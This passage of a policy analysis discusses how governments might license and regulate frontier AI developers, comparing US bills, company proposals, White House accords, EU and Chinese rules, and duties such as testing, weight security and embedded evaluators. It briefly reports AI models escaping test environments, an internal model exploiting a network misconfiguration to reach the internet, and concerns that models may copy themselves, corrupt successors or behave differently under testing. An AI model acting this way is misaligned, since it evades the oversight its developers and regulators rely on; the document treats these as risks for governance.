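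However, a public option would not have to match the newest models. If matching last year's best model costs about a ninth as much as building this year's, and a leading training run costs about $3.9 billion, the government could train a model one year behind for roughly $430 million, plus the costs of research, staff and operation. Such a model could limit prices for routine work, but not the prices of the newest models, where market power is most likely.

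Customers could also own a developer or a cloud provider together, as farmers own the dairy company Land O'Lakes. A cooperative has little reason to overcharge, since its owners are the ones paying. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a research cloud owned by universities, nonprofits and government, or a model in which people earn shares by contributing data. Goldstein and Salib reply that frontier developers currently put everything they earn into research, so user-owners would have no profits to share unless they cut that spending.

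Public ownership of the existing companies would be a much larger step. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax of 50 percent on the stock of the largest American AI companies, with the shares going into a public fund worth nearly $7 trillion (Cappelletti, 2026, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*). An independent commission would manage the fund and could block company decisions that hurt the public, and a first annual dividend of 5 percent, or about $350 billion, would pay everyone in the country about $1,000 (McNeal, 2026, *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*). The fund's value is an estimate based on share prices, which would fall if investors expected the commission to put other goals ahead of profit.

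In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls for full nationalization because he regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction that private owners should not control. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and these companies are worth about $14 trillion in total if half of their value is $7 trillion.

Ownership would also give the government a stake in the companies' success. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would then have a reason never to let them fail. That stake could also weaken safety regulation. If every voter received $1,000 a year from AI companies, an official who delayed a profitable but dangerous model would cut voters' income.

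## What would a license for frontier AI require, and how close are governments to one?

As of December 2026, no US federal statute requires the developer of a dangerous AI model to get permission before releasing it. Three proposals in Congress would change that to different degrees, and the White House already gets early access to some new models under a voluntary arrangement with companies. These approaches are hard to compare because a "license" can mean permission to run an AI company, to train a model, to use it internally or to release it.

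### Companies, training runs, internal use and release

A company license works like a bank charter. A bank needs a charter before it can take deposits, and supervisors check its managers, capital and controls for as long as it operates. Representative Jayapal's framework for a National AI Charter Act takes a similar approach. A charter suits duties that apply to everything a developer does, such as protecting its models from theft. But a well-run company can still build a dangerous model, and the regulator can't assess that model from a charter granted years earlier.

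A training license would require a developer to get approval before starting a large training run. It is the only one of these permissions that can prevent a dangerous model from being created. But the regulator would have the least evidence for this decision, because it would have no model to test. It would have to judge the developer's plan by the computing power involved, the security of the data center and the abilities of earlier models.

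After training, a developer's staff may use a model for months before customers see it, often as an agent with access to the company's systems. A license for public release does not cover this period, when thieves could steal the model or the model could escape its test environment. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of one of the bills in Congress, cites the risk of escape as a reason for legislation. She says companies' models already break out of test environments and hack into other companies' systems.

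A release license resembles the approval of a new medicine. The regulator can test the finished model and set different terms for different kinds of release. A developer can withdraw a model that customers reach through an API, but it can't take back published weights, so approval is the regulator's last chance to prevent misuse of an open-weight model.

Governments can combine these permissions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, separately certifies an aircraft's design, the factory that makes it, each plane and the airline that flies it.

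### What lawmakers have to decide

Every licensing law needs a trigger that determines who must apply. The trigger could be the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue or research spending, or what the model can do. A capability trigger is the most directly tied to the danger, but a developer can't be sure whether a model meets that trigger until after building and testing it.

The law also needs a standard for approval and a rule about who bears the burden of proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 500 models are too dangerous to release. An evaluator catches 9 of the 10 but also wrongly fails 49 of the 490 safe models, so only 9 of the 58 models that fail are dangerous. If developers have to prove safety, the regulator will block all 58. That is worthwhile if an average dangerous release does more than about five and a half times as much harm as an average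 safe release does good. The harm from a model that could help start a pandemic easily exceeds that threshold, while the harm from one that makes minor fraud easier may not. If the regulator has to prove danger, it will let most of the 58 through, probably including some of the 9 dangerous ones.

A second evaluation would reduce the conflict. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would clear 44 of the 49 safe models and confirm 8 of the 9 dangerous ones. But evaluators who use the same tests would make the same mistakes, so a regulator would gain little by hiring several of them.

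Those evaluators could be civil servants or employees of an independent verification organization, a private body that the government authorizes to test models or audit developers. Private bodies can pay higher salaries than the government, but they may go easy on a developer that chooses and pays them. A government could reduce that risk by assigning each developer an evaluator and paying the evaluator from a common fund.

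Lawmakers also have to decide whether a developer may proceed or must wait if the regulator doesn't answer in time. American drug law uses both rules. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it can't sell the drug until the agency approves it, however long that takes.

Delaying a release is expensive in a market where a lead lasts only a few months. If OpenAI's revenue exceeds its running costs by $12.5 billion a year, as in the earlier estimate, a new model that raised this margin by a fifth would add $2.5 billion a year. A 30-day review would then cost OpenAI about $200 million, and a 90-day review about $600 million. If the law let developers release a model whenever the regulator missed a deadline, they could gain by answering the regulator's questions slowly. The law could prevent this by pausing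 the deadline while the regulator waits for information.

Finally, a developer needs a way to appeal a refusal, and the government needs a way to withdraw approval. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies' decisions, an agency must normally give a license holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem before it withdraws the license. It can skip these steps if the holder broke the rules willfully or if public safety requires it. An agency that licensed AI would probably use the safety exception often, because someone could copy a model's dangerous answer in seconds.

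### The companies' proposals

OpenAI once wanted a stronger regulator than it does now. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke licenses when necessary. He also suggested independent audits and safety standards, such as tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape.

Two months later *Frontier AI Regulation*, an academic paper by Markus Anderljung, Anton Korinek and others, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, gave three reasons why ordinary product law might fail. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and capabilities spread quickly through theft, copying and open release. The paper concluded that the government would need safety standards, information from developers and some means of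 enforcement, with licensing as one option for enforcement. These reasons also bear on when to require a license. A regulator would have to test the finished model because capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and check the developer's security before the model exists because capabilities can spread by theft.

Senators soon turned the idea into bills. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* of 2024 would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. In September 2025, senators proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have barred the sale of an advanced system until it met federal safety criteria, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The Department of Energy would have run the tests. The bill was also meant to give Congress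 data on which to base later regulation.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law would require developers to submit a model for evaluation before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, would evaluate the model but could not block it, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan (2026) examined the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

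Khan also doubts that CAISI could do the work soon. There are no agreed methods for measuring a model's tendency to escape control, or for measuring recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. The blueprint would leave CAISI to develop them with the companies it evaluates. It would also rely on private assessors who don't exist yet. Khan suggests that with only about five frontier developers, a government team might be faster and more independent than private assessors.

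Anthropic's answer, eight days later, was closer to a license. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to airplanes and wants a regulator modeled on the FAA. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable, subject to protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Amodei leaves open whether the testers should work for a government agency or for private bodies that the government authorizes and inspects.

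The draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress, which Politico obtained in October, was narrower. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) gives the same thresholds. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. These grounds do not include automated research, the fourth risk on Amodei's June list.

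"Imminent" may be the most important word in the draft. An evaluator might find that a model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, but know of nobody who plans to try. The harm is foreseeable, but a developer's lawyers could argue that it isn't imminent until a particular attacker appears. An aviation regulator, by contrast, can ground a plane without predicting when it would crash.

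Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as payment didn't depend on the result, though evaluators might still hope to be hired again. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic's spokesperson described the draft as a version of the company's June framework and its contents as "sensible policies".

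In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with employee-like access inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. He still thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable. The essay is hard to reconcile with the October draft, because a government that can act only against an imminent disaster cannot set a speed limit.

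### Three bills in Congress

All three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in whether a developer needs approval even when nobody has found a danger. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
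|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Announced December 3 | Discussion draft | Revision of a July bill |
| Condition for release | Government approval | Government safety standards; Commerce Secretary can block | No binding federal standards; government can block |
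| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside companies, before internal use as well as release | Independent verification organizations |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | No | Yes, at CAISI's discretion | No |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

Of the three, only MONITOR creates a full licensing regime. Schiff announced it on December 3 in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies. That idea is closer to the SAFE AI Act, which would use government evaluators, than to MONITOR.

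MONITOR would require approval for a model's release, so a developer could train the model and use it for its own research before applying. Under SAFE, government evaluators would test the model before the developer's staff began to use it.

Northgate then gives an independent verification organization access to Plover. Suppose the evaluators ask Plover to break into a realistic copy of a hospital's computer network, and it succeeds in 4 of 20 attempts. They repeat the test with Northgate's safeguards switched on, and it succeeds once. They send their findings to the regulator in the Commerce Department, which has to decide whether one success in 20 is acceptable. A careful regulator would ask for more attempts, because 20 give only a rough estimate. A model whose true success rate was 15 percent would succeed at most once in about 18 percent of such tests.

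If the regulator refuses approval, Northgate cannot legally release Plover. It could improve the safeguards and apply again, or challenge the decision. If the regulator approves, it might allow access through an API, where Northgate can watch for attacks. It might also forbid Northgate from publishing the weights, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards.

The same test result would lead to different outcomes under the other proposals. OpenAI's blueprint would let Northgate release Plover whatever the evaluators found. Under Anthropic's October draft, the government would need to show that an attack causing more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, was foreseeable and imminent. The revised FRONTIER Act would allow the government to intervene if it considered Plover dangerous, but Northgate would not need approval to release it.

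A regulator would also have to decide which changes to an approved model need new approval, because developers change their models often. If Northgate trains Plover further in May and its success rate rises to half, the original test results no longer apply. Requiring new approval for every change would slow down repairs, including safety repairs, but requiring it only for new model names would be easy to evade. Aviation law distinguishes major from minor design changes, and MONITOR's regulator would need a similar distinction based on what the changed model can do.

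FRONTIER is the oldest of the three. It grew out of a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which also covered subjects such as AI literacy and workforce training, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That draft applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The first *FRONTIER Act* followed on July 23 and imposed greater duties on larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

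Some of the July bill's details matter for any license. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, notes that the bill cut the time for reporting a serious incident from 15 days to 72 hours. The bill also created a public register of large developers and required Congress's audit office to check every year whether AI auditors were still independent of the companies they audited. Another LessWrong commentary, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, objects that the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official in charge without the Senate confirmation that other under secretaries of commerce need. An official who depends on one cabinet member is poorly placed to refuse a politically favored company or approve a disfavored one.

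SAFE would give the government the most power. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from Jacobs's office, SAFE would include civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

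The draft's most unusual provision would let CAISI require a company to set and obey limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to their development. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, because inspectors can count chips but there is no agreed scale for capability. But input limits would slow progress less than they appear to. If Epoch AI's eight-month halving time holds, a developer that uses the same computing power each year gets the equivalent of 2.8 times as much as the year before. If CAISI allowed computing power to double each year, the effective increase would be nearly sixfold. Automated research could raise it further, and the human oversight requirement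 matters because a limit on computing power can't by itself stop AI systems from discovering better methods.

Interest in slowing development grew in the summer of 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as controlling when models above a given capability level appear in a jurisdiction. They think domestic rules could come first, and argue that American limits would also slow Chinese developers, who would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

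SAFE's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months later. If training costs kept falling at the rate used above, matching the best model available at enactment would cost about a fifth as much by the end of those 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. A shorter delay would help only if CAISI could hire evaluators and write standards in time.

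None of the bills is likely to pass in its present form this year. Any that haven't passed will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump can still veto legislation.

### What the White House already does

Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, which began with the executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* on June 2, 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and other bodies 60 days to set up a framework for frontier models. Defense One (2026) reported that they were to design a classified benchmark for deciding which models are "covered frontier models".

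The NSA uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model is covered, and informs the developer where it thinks this appropriate. A participating developer can ask in advance whether a model it is still building is likely to be covered, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Otherwise, a company might release a covered model by mistake, because it can't see the test.

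The government then has 30 days for its review. A draft from May had proposed 90 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump called off the signing planned for May 21, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Companies take part voluntarily, though heise online suggests that the government is pressuring them to do so.

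The administration added a second arrangement on September 29, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), oversees the effort. It adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

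The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published a timetable agreed with the companies. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor just by signing a contract.

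One duty, incident reporting, may already be compulsory. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) reports that the White House made it mandatory for all AI companies on October 9, with no clear penalty for noncompliance. Even if this is right, reporting an incident afterward does not require a company to get permission first. Agencies could also use older powers, such as export controls, against a particular model, but Congress did not design these as a general safety review.

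Under both MONITOR and the June framework, a developer shows an advanced model to someone outside the company before customers can use it, so the claim that MONITOR would formalize current practice is partly right. But the framework lacks nearly everything that makes a license binding. Developers can decline to join it, and it gives the government no power to refuse a release. MONITOR would apply even to companies that don't volunteer, and it would make releasing a model without approval illegal.

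The testers would also change. Private evaluators lack the NSA's classified knowledge of how foreign governments attack computer networks. But outsiders can't check a secret benchmark, and a company can't easily challenge the result. An independent verification organization could publish its methods. The auditors that companies hire under the September accord could later become such organizations if the government authorized them and set their standards.

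### Europe, China and the American states

The European Union regulates frontier models mainly after they reach the market, and developers do not need the European Commission's approval before release. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

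Since August 2, 2026, however, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These are strong powers to withdraw a product, but the Commission has to act first. Northgate could launch Plover in Europe on its own judgment and sell it until the Commission objected. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it places few limits on a model that a company uses only internally.

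China is closer to requiring a license. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if their service could influence public opinion, which covers most chatbots. In practice, this works as permission to launch. Much of the assessment concerns political content, so registration is not good evidence that a model can't help with a cyberattack.

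The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois are all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and a report whenever they release a new frontier model. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, but the law doesn't require developers to get state approval.

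These laws can still make a later license easier to run. A regulator could start with the reports developers already publish and compare their predictions with later incidents. A company that has publicly promised to test for a particular danger would also find it harder to object when a regulator asks for the results.

Federal law could replace state AI laws before a working federal system exists. A Senate draft from September would have let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's October draft would also override at least some of them. Khan warns that if Congress overrode state laws before CAISI had working methods, it would replace the state duties with federal ones that existed only on paper. All three December proposals avoid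 this problem by letting states keep stronger laws.

### Should the trigger be the model or the company?

California's law uses both kinds of trigger. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it reserves the heaviest duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Dean Ball, a policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that whether the rules apply should depend mainly on features of the company, such as how much it spends on AI research. They suggested a threshold of around $1 billion a year as an example.

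They think training computation has become a poor guide to what a model can do, because developers now get large improvements from reinforcement learning and from letting a model calculate longer before it answers. A fixed threshold also goes out of date. Cheaper chips allow developers far behind the frontier to cross it, while better methods allow models as capable as those it once covered to be trained with too little computation to reach it. At the eight-month halving rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today will take about 3.5 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two.

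Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many of the dangers come from how a company behaves rather than from the properties of one model. A developer may protect its weights badly, give an internal agent too much access or ignore a warning from its staff. A regulator that examines one release at a time could approve a series of models without noticing any of these problems. Research budgets are also known before a training run starts, so a company would know in advance to prepare for supervision, and universities and small start-ups would know they were exempt.

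A spending threshold needs rules to stop companies from splitting up to stay below it. If a developer moved half of its research to a subsidiary, the regulator would have to add the two companies' spending together, as California does with revenue. It would also need to decide whether the cost of renting chips counts as research spending when the company uses the same chips to serve customers.

Fast followers are a harder problem for a spending threshold. Suppose the leader spends $9 billion on research this year after tripling its budget every year, while the cost of matching any given model halves every eight months. A company one year behind can now match the leader's $3 billion of work from last year for about $1 billion. A company two years behind can match the leader's $1 billion of work from two years ago for about $125 million. A $1 billion threshold would barely catch the first company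 and would miss the second. A model that can help make a biological weapon is no safer because the leaders could build it two years earlier, so this gap matters unless only the newest models are dangerous. A spending trigger is therefore better suited to supervising a company's security and internal use than to deciding which models need permission for release. For release decisions, the regulator also needs a test of what the model can do.

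## Which safety obligations could these regimes impose?

A license or utility statute makes AI safer only through the duties that lawmakers attach to it. Seven such duties appear in current proposals or have long records in other industries. Congress could impose most of them by ordinary law, regardless of how many developers that law covers.

| Duty | Does it need a concentrated market? | Does it need a license? |
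|---|---|---|
| Testing to a standard | No | Only if no model may be released until it passes |
| Security of model weights | No | No |
| Incident reporting | No | No |
| Resident inspectors | No, but a few large firms are cheaper to inspect | No, though a license makes access easier to enforce |
| Minimum safety spending | Only if a commission puts the cost into prices | No |
| Approval of major changes | No | Yes |
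| Orders to halt | No, and a single supplier is harder to halt | No |

### Why customers buy too little safety

The economist Spence showed in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975) that a monopolist sets quality to suit its marginal customer, the one closest to leaving, and not its average customer. Rank customers by what they would pay, and let P(x, q) be the most that customer x would pay for a service of quality q. A monopolist that serves Q customers at a single price can charge P(Q, q). A small improvement lets it raise that price for all Q customers, so it improves quality until

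Q × ∂P(Q, q)/∂q = ∂C/∂q,

where C is its total cost. The best quality for society, at the same number of customers, satisfies

∫₀^Q ∂P(x, q)/∂q dx = ∂C/∂q.

The integral adds up what the improvement is worth to every customer, while the monopolist multiplies the marginal customer's valuation by Q.

A developer with a million business customers might be able to improve reliability at a cost of $12 per customer. The improvement is worth $20 to the average customer, but only $5 to the one closest to leaving. The developer can therefore raise its price by only $5 without losing anyone, which would bring in $5 million for an improvement that costs $12 million. It doesn't make the improvement, even though it would be worth $20 million to customers as a group. A developer can also provide too much quality, if the customer closest to leaving values it more than the average customer does.

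A regulator can't correct this by looking at prices, because prices don't show how much the other customers value quality. Spence suggested that rate-of-return regulation may have some merit. It tends to encourage too much investment, which can offset a monopolist's tendency to provide too little quality if better quality requires more capital.

Competition helps customers who want better quality, but not people who aren't customers. Suppose a safeguard against misuse costs $12 per customer, is worth $1 to the customer, and prevents $40 of expected harm to others. A monopolist has no reason to install it. A developer with competitors that installs it and raises its price to cover the cost will lose business to rivals that don't. If every developer has a duty to install it, none loses customers to a less careful rival.

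Liability for damages would make developers consider some of the harm their models could cause. But a company can't lose more than it owns, and a pandemic could do far more damage than that.

### Testing, security and incident reports

A testing duty can specify a result or a procedure. *Nuclear Power Regulation*, a 1987 article, describes the same choice for reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could set a level of safety and check that plants met it, or prescribe each step of construction and operation. It did both, but mostly prescribed steps. When its predecessor wrote the early rules, nobody had a practical way to calculate how safe a whole plant was.

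AI regulators have a similar problem with loss of control, because there is no agreed way to measure it. They could set numerical limits for narrower dangers, such as how often a model helps with a forbidden request. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. That is practical if a computer can run and grade the attempts, but not if each one needs a volunteer in a biology laboratory. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may be false if the model can distinguish between the two.

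Some evidence suggests that careful review before operation improves safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that American reactors with longer operating-license reviews later had lower rates of reportable safety events. Longer reviews may have found more faults, but these reactors may also have differed in design or management.

A security duty requires a developer to protect its model's weights (the trained parameters) from theft and to keep the model itself from escaping. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) calls training security the least controversial of the current proposals, although Lorica is generally cautious about new regulation. In September, an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused some training, cut off live internet access, added layers of isolation and used its strongest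 models to test the defenses.

Inspectors can check many of the measures that protect a model's weights without judging how capable the model is. One is a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights. Copying two terabytes of weights takes about four and a half hours at a billion bits per second, but about six months at a million, which gives the developer time to notice. A duty to keep weights secret can't apply to published weights, so lawmakers would have to decide separately which models' weights a developer may publish.

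Incident reports help only if companies have a reason to look for problems. Until 2007, the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) paid managers bonuses if their crews reported fewer gas leaks, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *PG&E shorted gas-system safety, audit finds*. The low leak counts from that period were a poor guide to safety. After the bonuses ended, the company had to reinspect its whole distribution system, and crews reported nearly ten times as many high-priority leaks a year.

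A regulator that punished AI developers for each incident they reported would give them a reason to hide incidents. American aviation has avoided this since 1976 with a reporting system that NASA runs. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations can usually avoid a penalty. An AI regulator could likewise reserve its heaviest fines for incidents that a developer hid.

### Resident inspectors and invited evaluators

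A test of a finished model can miss dangers that arise earlier. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a misaligned model could run unauthorized copies of itself inside a company, or try to corrupt its successor, long before release. An evaluator has to be inside the company to see this behavior.

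The NRC has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. Its rules require owners to give inspectors the same access as plant employees, and it moves inspectors to other sites after several years so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. Inspectors don't normally shut down a plant themselves, but the NRC can order a shutdown based on what they find.

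In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a six-member team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic compared the team's role to that of resident bank examiners. A month later, OpenAI announced narrower agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

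| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | Nuclear resident inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Company's permission | Agreements with the company | Federal law |
| Scope | Employee-like | Agreed subjects and periods | Same access as plant employees |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact | Assessors publish; OpenAI can redact and request delays | NRC publishes inspection reports |
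| Power to stop an activity | None | None | NRC can order a shutdown |

Anthropic's evaluators have already publicly disagreed with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator under the company's control probably wouldn't have published that finding.

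However, readers can't fully check METR's conclusions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. These terms were better than those for a lighter review in October, when Anthropic could veto publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) notes, however, that Anthropic made no redactions.

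OpenAI's arrangements are more like research projects. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Altman had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot fell short of Altman's pledge.

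The main weakness of both programs is that the companies can end them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also argues that METR is too small and too close to the industry, since some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and it shares a research center with some of them. A statute could grant authority that companies can't revoke and set rules on conflicts of interest, but it couldn't quickly supply more experts.

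Legal powers are also useless if regulators don't use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as similar banks typically had. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors hadn't acted forcefully enough.

Inspection doesn't legally require a concentrated market, but more firms require more inspectors. Placing a team of six specialists at each of three leading developers would take 18 people, while doing so at all 47 language-model developers that the OECD counted in April would take 282.

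### Paying for safety through prices

Utility regulation could also stop safety spending from reducing a developer's profit. The imaginary developer in the earlier example collects $18 billion a year and keeps $3 billion as a return for its investors. Its engineers think it should spend another $1 billion a year on safety. The table shows the developer's return, in billions of dollars, if it spends the full $1 billion or only $600 million.

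| How the price is set | Return if it spends $1 billion | Return if it spends $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| Competition keeps revenue at $18 billion | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| A commission raises allowed revenue to $19 billion | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| The commission does so, but customers get back unspent money | 3.0 | 3.0 |

When the commission allows the extra revenue, customers pay about 6 percent more and the developer can spend $1 billion on safety without reducing its return. But the developer can still make $400 million by spending less than it promised. Refunding the unspent money to customers removes that incentive. The commission still has to check how the money is spent, because with a refund the developer gains nothing from spending it well.

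This method works only if the developer has market power. If customers can switch to a developer that doesn't spend the extra money, the approved price won't bring in the approved revenue. In a competitive market, a safety duty that applies to every developer can have a similar effect without a commission, because it raises all developers' costs and prices rise to cover them.

A minimum spending duty on its own, such as a rule that developers devote a tenth of their computing power to safety, does not depend on market power or a license, but it does require a definition of safety spending. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a developer could meet much of the minimum by relabeling work it would have done anyway.

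### PG&E's pipeline spending

On September 9, 2010, a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. Federal investigators traced the rupture to a badly welded section that PG&E had installed in 1956, and to an inspection program that failed to find it.

PG&E's prices included money for pipeline safety. Settlements usually fixed its gas-transmission rates for several years at a time, so it could keep much of what it saved. Staff of the California Public Utilities Commission argued in the *Opening Brief of the Consumer Protection and Safety Division* (2013) that PG&E had cut safety work to increase profit. Under its original plan, it would have replaced 165 miles of transmission pipe between 2000 and 2010, but it replaced 25. From 2005 to 2008 it inspected an average of 125 miles a year with devices that travel inside the pipe, but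 in 2009 and 2010 it inspected only 26 miles a year this way. It made more use of a cheaper method, digging up the pipe in selected places to check for corrosion. PG&E's engineers wrote in 2008 that they strongly preferred the internal devices for high-stress pipes but didn't have the budget for them.

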